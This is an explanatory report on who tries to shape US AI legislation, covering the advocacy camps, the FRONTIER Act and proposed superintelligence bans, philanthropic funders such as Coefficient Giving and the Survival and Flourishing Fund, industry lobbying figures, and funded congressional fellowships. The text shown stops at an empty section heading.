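# How AI Safety Advocates Influence Legislators, and How Far the Public Can See Who Funds and Drives AI Policy

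## Who is trying to shape AI law, and what they want

AI policy advocacy is the effort by companies, nonprofits, unions and individuals to influence the laws that govern artificial intelligence. Groups that warn of catastrophic risk from AI have won support among legislators, most visibly in the United States and the United Kingdom. The US Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so much of the American debate is about what individual states have done. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to disclose safety information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and laws usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them.

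The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which a majority of voters said AI and data centers were a big influence on their vote. The question combined the two, so the poll doesn't show how many voters were thinking of catastrophic risk or of their electricity bills.

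### The camps

AI safety advocates press for rules mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, or the loss of human control over it. These advocates include Encode AI, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a rush to superintelligence.

The camp has roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. EA funded much of the early AI safety field. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell to measure how much good charities do, and two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill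 and Toby Ord began asking people to give a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. Catastrophic risk joined poverty and factory farming as a main cause, partly through longtermism, the view that humanity's long-run future has great moral weight. The camp was also influenced by rationalism, an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could kill everyone. The EA label is now a political liability. Sam Bankman-Fried, a vocal supporter of the movement, went to prison for fraud, and many in the Trump administration blame EA for exaggerated fears about AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, though Karnofsky is his former roommate and brother-in-law.

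Light-touch groups want few AI rules, and usually want the federal government to set them. They include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the trade associations NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), and think tanks such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) urged the White House to regulate harms and leave model development alone. It compared this to how the law punishes people who use a computer to hurt somebody but doesn't dictate how to build one. It also argued that compliance rules fall hardest on start-ups, some of which have no lawyer on staff.

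That last point is close to an accusation of regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Paperwork that only a rich company can afford keeps its competitors out. The strength of the accusation depends on whom a rule covers, and the main frontier-model bill in the House covers only developers working at a scale far beyond most start-ups. Unions make a similar accusation, but about limits on regulation. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called an earlier draft of that bill a "giveaway to the AI industry" because it would have blocked state laws.

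AI companies are divided. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, describes Anthropic paying for a group that defends state laws, while the president of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, helps pay for one that wants a national approach. Another main funder of the second group is a16z, an investor in OpenAI. Yet when Amodei called in September 2026 for leading firms to slow down, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk also supported letting safety measures catch up. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger, according to the Associated Press account in Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI's two positions do not strictly conflict, since a company can want both a slowdown and a single national standard, but they make it hard to say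 which camp the company is in.

Civil-rights, labour and child-safety groups often sign the same letters as the safety advocates, but for other reasons. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organisations, wrote to House Democrats in July about AI systems that steered landlords away from qualified Black and Latino renters and wrongly ended disabled people's benefits. It asked for bias testing, privacy protections, retraining for workers and "disparate impact" liability, which lets people sue over a discriminatory effect without proving intent. Child-safety groups concentrate on chatbots. The nonprofit Common Sense Media praised a California bill that would require companion chatbots to respond when a child signals self-harm (*Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023*, 2026).

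AI safety groups also sign letters led by other movements. Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the civil-rights letter, and the Future of Life Institute signed a labour-led letter after the organisers had delivered it, according to a note on Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). A long list of signatures can therefore hide quite different priorities among the signatories.

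On the main disputes the camps stand roughly like this:

| Camp | Transparency and audits for frontier models | Federal law overriding state AI laws | Slowing or banning work towards superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | For | Mostly against, unless the federal law is strong and the override narrow | Split: some seek a ban, others work only on disclosure and audits |
| Light-touch groups | Open to a federal framework, wary of audits | For | Against |
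| AI companies | Several accept voluntary outside review | Divided | Divided |
| Civil-rights, labour and child-safety groups | For, with bias, jobs and children first | Against a broad override; many would accept a federal minimum | Not a main demand |

### Transparency and audits

The least divisive idea is to require the largest developers to disclose how they manage risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. They turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. Under the bill, developers would publish a plan for managing risk, submit to independent audits and report serious safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official. Larger developers would have more duties, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER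 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill also goes beyond disclosure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called a bill sponsored by Lori Trahan "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the same bill as "light-touch", which shows how loosely people use these labels. Both remarks come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that Trahan's office published, so they don't indicate how much opposition the bill faces.

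Industry groups were less enthusiastic. NetChoice said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the conversation about a federal framework but did not endorse the FRONTIER Act.

Much of the disagreement is over what an audit should examine. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would look at catastrophic risk, while the Leadership Conference wants auditors to look for discrimination in housing, credit, hiring and health care. A model could pass an audit for catastrophic risk without ever being checked for discrimination. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, told a December panel that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, raised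 the conflict of interest in letting companies choose and pay their own auditors (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The companies have accepted a weak form of outside review. In September 2026 the leaders of Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and an external auditor or evaluator. It is fewer than 400 words long and states no mechanism for holding a company liable, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* Musk, one of the signers, described it as "grading each other's homework".

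### Preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. When Congress expressly preempts state law, it usually specifies which kinds of law it is displacing, and Just Security notes that the scope depends on the wording. People who disagree about preemption in principle therefore often end up arguing over the wording of a clause.

Supporters want one rulebook. Schruers argues that states may define AI products differently, and that the cost of keeping up falls heavily on smaller businesses. CCIA's chief economist estimates that one rulebook would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he expects. The estimate therefore depends largely on CCIA's own assumptions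 about adoption.

Opponents reply that only states are writing AI rules quickly. The June draft would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. Fiefia objected to a freeze of that length, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". Accounts differed on how much existing law the draft would have overridden. The Washington Examiner reported that it would override a California law on disclosing training data but leave several other recent state measures in place. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said the draft traded away existing child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws.

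Few of the opponents object to a national law as such. In a June letter in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the signatories conceded that the draft had worthwhile provisions and asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor" (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, 2026). Under this approach, which lawyers call floor preemption, the federal law overrides weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones standing. The signatories call the alternative a ceiling. Suppose a federal law required one audit a year, one state required none and another required two. Under a floor, companies in the first state would have to start auditing, and the second state could keep its stricter rule. Under a ceiling, companies everywhere would have to do one audit a year.

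The FRONTIER Act was at first closer to a narrow ceiling. It would have barred new state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but spared laws that protect minors and laws that apply to everyone. This narrower scope led Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to support the bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in November Trahan proposed changing the bill to a floor. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Obernolte had not signed on. His hesitation is understandable because a floor would give companies a national minimum but not the single set of rules they have been asking for, and someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

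### Slowing down or banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all fields. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The number of signatories later passed 71,000.

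Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make the ban permanent and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The definition of superintelligence matters more than the penalty because it determines how soon the ban would apply to AI systems. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That ban would apply much sooner than one limited to systems that far outperform people, and signing the 2025 statement does not imply agreement with it.

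Crowell & Moring surveys several proposals that go further than disclosure but stop short of a ban. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep a working off switch. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design their successors, until safeguards exist. A legislator who says they support "AI safety" may mean any of these measures, from disclosure to a ban.

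Light-touch groups reject the ban outright. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called it "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical advances and lower prices. Sanders and Casar base their case for the ban on the claim that developers cannot control what they are building, and anyone who accepts that claim will give these benefits much less weight.

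### The legal forms

US law sorts political organisations by what they may do and what they must reveal:

- A 501(c)(3) is a charity. It may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates.
- A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy nonprofit. It may lobby freely and do some election work, and it generally need not name its donors publicly.
- A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend without limit on elections. It must disclose its donors and may not coordinate its spending with candidates.
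- Hard money is a donation made directly to a candidate's campaign. The law limits its size and requires disclosure.

Both sides combine PACs with 501(c)(4) groups. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* links Leading the Future, a super PAC on the light-touch side, to a 501(c)(4), and Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) on the safety side, to three PACs.

### What counts as success

Advocates and their critics both tend to talk about "influence" as if it were one thing. It helps to separate four levels.

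The lowest level of influence is access, meaning that a legislator or an aide listens to the advocate. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act took comments for seven weeks between the draft and the bill, which gave everyone who commented a form of access. The next level is stated support, such as co-sponsoring a bill or joining a caucus. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but membership doesn't commit them to any particular law. A vote is harder to get and puts a legislator on record. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Five months later, the White House tried to curb the same laws by executive order.

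The highest level is an enacted law, and success at lower levels does not guarantee it. CCIA put its objections to a broad Connecticut AI bill before a committee in March 2026 and asked the governor for a veto in May, but he signed it. Enactment is not always final, either. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a version that, according to the privacy group EPIC, dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

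## Who pays for advocacy on AI policy

Much of the AI safety camp's known funding comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology and give through professional grantmakers. Companies mostly pay lobbyists out of their own budgets. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about both, because the grantmakers publish many of their grants and the lobbyists file disclosures with Congress. The two sets of figures measure different things, though people often quote them as if they were equivalent.

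### Dustin Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give their money away through their foundation, Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that instead of hiring their own staff, they worked with GiveWell to create a separate project that chooses grants. That project became Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The total includes funding for global health and farm animal welfare.

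The AI portion is growing fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

The AI grants that the post describes are all for research or measurement, so the totals above should not be read as a lobbying budget. The grants are $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation researching how to make AI systems do what people intend; more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab; $68 million for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress; and $10 million to get mathematicians working on AI safety. They total about $308 million, some of it spread over several years. The post gives no total for policy work, although Coefficient recently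 hired Caleb Watney to lead that work in Washington.

Research funding can still influence policy, and Open Philanthropy thinks its grants have. The organization gave more than $580 million to build up the AI safety field, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Berger wrote in 2024 that without its grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act" on chatbots. Because this is a funder's assessment of its own grants, it is weak evidence that they worked, but better evidence of what the funder hoped they would achieve.

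Some grants are more closely tied to legislation. Open Philanthropy's grant list includes $240,597 for an initiative on AI chip export controls at the Institute for Security and Technology. Open Philanthropy has also funded the Horizon fellowships, which place specialists in government offices. The public list is incomplete. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds up Coefficient's public grants but has no total for the non-public ones.

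### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its rounds have grown from about $2 million in late 2019 to more than $34 million in 2025, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and later results. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside breakdown, puts AI's share of the 2025 money at 86%. SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

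Each of the fund's evaluators estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and the estimate falls as the applicant gets more money. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software uses the estimates and weights to suggest grants, which Tallinn can adjust. In 2025 there were twelve evaluators, three of whom chose to stay anonymous.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the results by recipient. These are some of the groups that work on policy or public debate:

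| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Of which already advanced | Charity that receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $95,000 | AI Futures Project |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | $200,000 | The Hack Foundation |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | $20,000 | Tarbell Center |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 | $130,000 | Foundation for American Innovation |
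| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $285,000 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
| Encode AI | $516,000 | $234,000 | Encode AI Corporation |
| Secure AI Project | $383,000 | $520,000 (more than the final recommendation) | Secure AI Project |

When the fund announced the round, $18.4 million of the recommended $34.3 million had not yet been paid, and another $9.7 million depended on recipients raising matching donations.

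Money can be traced from Tallinn to the AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls on AI and argues for regulation. In 2025 the fund recommended $1,635,000 for the institute, after advancing $200,000 before the round ended. The payee is The Hack Foundation, a charity that takes in money on behalf of other projects. The stated purpose is general support, which can cover a poll, a salary or the rent, so the list doesn't show how the institute spent the money. Without the fund's own list, an outsider would have trouble connecting Tallinn with the institute.

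Samuel Hammond praised the FRONTIER Act, and his think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, was in line for $777,000 from one of the AI safety camp's main donors. Nothing suggests that the grant bought his opinion, but anyone counting his endorsement as independent support from outside the camp would still want to know about it.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute both receives and gives grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy has funded it too. The institute gave between $100,000 and $1 million to the Tarbell Center, which Open Philanthropy also supports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The donors a group lists may therefore not be independent sources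 of money, since one may fund another. The newspaper learned of the institute's gift from the Tarbell Center and could not find it in the institute's latest tax filings, which ended with 2023.

### The investments in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Critics of the safety camp often cite these investments. Alexander Muse, a conservative commentator who publishes the newsletter amuse, argues that Tallinn is both an early owner of an AI company and a funder of groups presented to the public as independent voices. Muse sees the federal rules those groups want as regulatory capture, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing what the groups say.

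The financial interest is documented, but there is no record of any instruction. Anyone who owns part of Anthropic gains if regulation hurts its rivals more than it hurts Anthropic.

But the dates don't fit the idea that the investments explain the giving. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety years before Anthropic existed, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, now Anthropic's main competitor. Tallinn's fund was making grants by 2019. Some of the grants also don't look like ones that a protective shareholder would choose. The recommended grants in Tallinn's 2025 round included $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, a step that would badly hurt the value of Anthropic's shares. Most of that sum depended on matching donations.

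A funder could still shape advocacy more subtly, by passing over the groups that are hardest on a company it has ties to. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A rejected applicant can't see the funder's reasons, and Coefficient says it turns down many good proposals. One could test the charge by checking whether Coefficient's grantees criticise Anthropic less than they criticise OpenAI or Google for similar conduct. Neither Elmore's accusation nor Muse's essay includes that comparison.

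The investors have answered the criticism in different ways. Tallinn has called it fair and described a rough policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He also doubts that declining to invest would have left the world better off, since other investors would have supplied the money. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to a charity in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The transfer removes most of his personal profit motive, but it also means the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

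Berger denies that Coefficient speaks for Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in an interview for Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. But the personal ties are close. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, which his brother-in-law runs.

### The coming money from AI company shares

The investors' stakes may soon look small next to what Anthropic's founders and employees could give away. In February 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, then let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or roughly $37.8 billion at that valuation. These figures are from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Coefficient is Transformer's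 main funder and the Tarbell Center publishes it, so its backers might share in or compete with the windfall it was covering.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made a larger estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, counting those of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to $37 billion. The estimate depends on both companies going public at high prices and on people keeping their promises. Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff have signed the effective altruists' pledge to give away a tenth of their income, but it is not legally binding. Much of the money may also go to other causes, such as malaria prevention.

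Even a small fraction of this money would transform AI advocacy and make the conflict of interest much harder to avoid. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has pointed out that its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. TNW, a technology news site, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

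In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht is more worried about a shortage of organisations to fund than about conflicts of interest. He writes that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington are ready to take large sums. He says they all follow the same strategy of waiting for a better deal and staying allied with unions and child-safety groups that oppose federal preemption. His main example is the June draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft offered real safety gains in return for overriding state laws, but the leading safety groups opposed it, which left donors who would have accepted that trade with almost no one to fund.

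Leicht thinks that concentrated money also attracts opposition. If a few similar organisations hold all the funds, opponents can raise money and run advertisements against them, and may cancel out their spending while spending much less. He therefore wants many separate groups, including conservative, pro-technology and left-populist ones, each with its own donors and message. He thinks existing grantmakers should start building these groups before the new millionaires arrive.

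Leicht argues that extra money soon stops helping a movement. Once a group can afford to develop a message and interest some politicians in it, further spending mostly goes into expensive election fights. He takes seriously the objection that a movement wins by agreeing on a strategy and putting all its resources behind it. He admits that he liked the June draft, so he isn't a neutral judge of the groups that opposed it. His evidence that concentration causes backlash comes mainly from one election cycle.

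Leicht's plan has a drawback for the public that he mostly leaves aside. A voter can learn what one large, well-known safety organisation wants and who pays for it. Twenty smaller groups, each appealing to a different political camp, could share a few dozen donors from the same two companies without looking connected. Legislators can learn something from the groups' variety if they really disagree, as Leicht hopes, but otherwise it just makes their shared funding harder to recognise.

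### Paying for journalists

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to cover AI for a year at established news organisations. Hosts have included Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News, The Verge, The Information, the Los Angeles Times and the South China Morning Post. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

The Tarbell Center's largest donor is Coefficient Giving. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute, the EA Infrastructure Fund and several smaller donors, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Open Philanthropy saw training reporters as part of building a movement. It recommended an early grant of $575,000 to Training for Good, an organisation supporting the fellowship, and placed the grant under its aim of growing the community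 of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risk.

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Many articles described harms, such as deepfakes, chatbots encouraging eating disorders, and models misleading their users. It also found some favourable stories. The newspaper presents this as donors paying for coverage that amplifies their fears, but it doesn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. Harms are a common subject in technology reporting, and several of the topics it lists, including cheating, bias and the energy use of data centres, are not specific to effective altruists.

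Cillian Crosson, the centre's executive director, replied that it "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. Editors at the host newsroom check a fellow's work as they would anyone else's. In at least one awkward case, when the NBC fellow reported on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics against its critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC disclosed that the institute helps fund Tarbell.

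Editorial independence does not fully answer the criticism, because donors can affect how much a newsroom writes about AI without changing what its reporters write. They are paying for a reporter the newsroom might not otherwise employ. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. The centre refuses contributions from companies developing frontier AI and from their employees, whose work the fellows cover, but it accepts money from advocacy groups that the fellows also cover.

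The Tarbell Center has also given up money for reputational reasons. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, a donation platform, after Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who used to run Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

### Industry's lobbyists

The most-quoted figures on AI lobbying come from Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours strict regulation. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 people lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022.

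*AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026), an article for the news site Sludge, gives a larger number, 6,110, for the lobbyists working on AI in 2025. That number actually counts pairings of a lobbyist and a client, so someone who lobbies on AI for five companies is counted five times. The confusion is understandable because Tanglis and O'Grady themselves write that clients "hired" 6,110 lobbyists. But if 6,110 were a headcount, it would be 45% of all federal lobbyists, and Moore's own headline gives the share as one in four.

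Dividing one of these numbers by the other gives an average of about 1.3 AI clients per AI lobbyist in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025, so the boom involved both more lobbyists and more work for each.

Corporations and their trade groups account for 5,016 of the pairings, or 82%. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and the accounting software company Intuit with 51. Andreessen Horowitz had 42. The other 1,094 pairings belong to unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients.

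These counts are a poor measure of how hard anyone lobbied on AI. A single mention of AI in a filing is enough to be counted, and nearly all of these lobbyists also work on other issues. The corporate clients include hospitals, retailers and Netflix, and less than a third of the corporate pairings come from software and services companies. Corporate clients, such as Anthropic, don't necessarily oppose regulation. The search also misses some lobbying, such as work on data centers that a filing describes only as "energy infrastructure".

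Figures for lobbying spending are also hard to compare. Issue One, a nonpartisan group that tracks political money, counted $50 million in federal lobbying by technology and AI companies in the first nine months of 2025 (Quartz, 2025). Moore reports more than $105 million by 11 Big Tech companies over the whole year. The extra three months can't explain all of that difference, so the two totals probably cover different sets of companies. Neither total separates AI from tax, antitrust or the companies' other lobbying issues.

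The AI developers were also adding people in Washington. OpenAI said it would open its first office there at the start of 2026, and Anthropic planned to open one and double its local staff. Both also belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group with its own lobbyists.

### Comparing like with like

Comparing Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 with the $105 million that 11 technology companies spent on lobbying gives the misleading impression that the safety camp is more than three times richer. Nearly all of the companies' $105 million paid for lobbying, while much of Coefficient's money paid for laboratories, computing and training. The industry's counterpart to those grants would be what companies spend on their own safety research, academic grants and think tanks, which lobbying totals leave out.

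A rougher but fairer comparison uses four recipients from Tallinn's 2025 round that press directly for AI rules: the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Their recommended grants total about $3.3 million, roughly a tenth of the round. The 11 companies spent over 30 times as much on federal lobbying. Counting the groups' other donors and excluding the companies' extensive lobbying on other issues would lower that ratio, but adding the Chamber of Commerce, Andreessen Horowitz and hundreds of smaller corporate clients would raise it.

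Lobbyist headcounts also show companies far ahead in paid lobbying, though nobody can say precisely by how much. Corporate clients had nearly five lobbyist pairings for every non-corporate one, and AI safety groups are only part of the non-corporate side. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing quickly, with Coefficient's AI commitments set to roughly triple in a single year. Election spending should be counted separately, because a single company or investor can spend more on elections than these four groups received from Tallinn's entire round.

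## Paying for experts in legislators' offices

Some of the AI safety camp's philanthropic money pays people who work in Congress. A congressional fellow works in a member's office or for a committee, usually for a year or two, while an outside organisation pays the salary. The practice is much older than the debate about AI. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) lists fellows from as early as 1973, and the U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) includes programmes for geologists, veterans and specialists in ageing. Offices like fellows because they are skilled and the office doesn't have to pay them. According to Brookings Institution figures, House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015.

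### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the process for fellows starting in 2027. Applicants need no policy experience. They answer written questions, do interviews and complete a short paid work test. From January to March, those selected train part-time and online, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

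Fellows look for a host in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get more than one offer. When the placement begins, typically in the summer, Horizon starts paying them and the host starts directing their work.

An ordinary fellow earns a base salary of $130,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. The fellowship lasts a year and may be extended if both sides agree. In 2023 the usual base was $105,000. Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, said then that he didn't want pay to deter people or to attract anyone who would later refuse a government salary (*The Chronicle of Philanthropy's Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). Horizon has since added a senior level that pays $190,000 or more, for people with about 12 years' experience who may advise senior decision-makers.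 Junior fellows earn $78,000 and can be placed only at think tanks.

### What the rules allow

The House normally forbids private money for official work. In 1977 it banned "unofficial office accounts", and an ethics committee soon extended the ban to donated labour. Fellowships are an exception, but the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) requires that a programme mainly benefit the fellow's education and not give special interests an undue advantage. The office may not assign work that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. In one of the manual's examples, a pharmaceutical company pays a scientist's salary while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her help as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

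The Senate has a similar rule that requires more paperwork. Under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, anyone who works full-time in an office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the code of conduct. The fellow's supervisor must report who pays the fellow and how much when the fellowship starts, every quarter, and when it ends. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) tells offices to file these forms with the Office of Public Records. Fellows whose salary is above a threshold ($132,552 in 2021) must also disclose their personal finances.

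Many offices have ignored the paperwork. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, checked 442 Senate reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018 and found that about 14% didn't name the source of the fellow's pay. Unfiled forms were a larger problem. AAAS's directory listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, but POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found that only 30% of those fellows had submitted both required forms. The public could read the Senate forms only by visiting the records office, and the House required no disclosure at all.

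A Senate form can be complete without showing where a fellowship programme gets its money. For example, a form could correctly list Horizon as the source of a fellow's pay, but a reader would have to look elsewhere to find out who funds Horizon.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies take staff from universities, state governments and other eligible organisations on assignments of up to two years. Eligible organisations can include nonprofits that advise governments or do research for them. Several news reports also cite the Act as the basis for fellowships in Congress, but the House manual bases them on the exception to its own ban.

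An archived federal guide, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, told agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on these assignments or use the programme to help people change careers. Horizon openly promotes its fellowship as the start of a career in public service. If the guidance still applies and Horizon's agency placements use the Act, that promotion is hard to reconcile with the guidance. Outsiders would struggle to check this. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the government's personnel office lacked complete data on how agencies use the programme.

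### Horizon and its first funder

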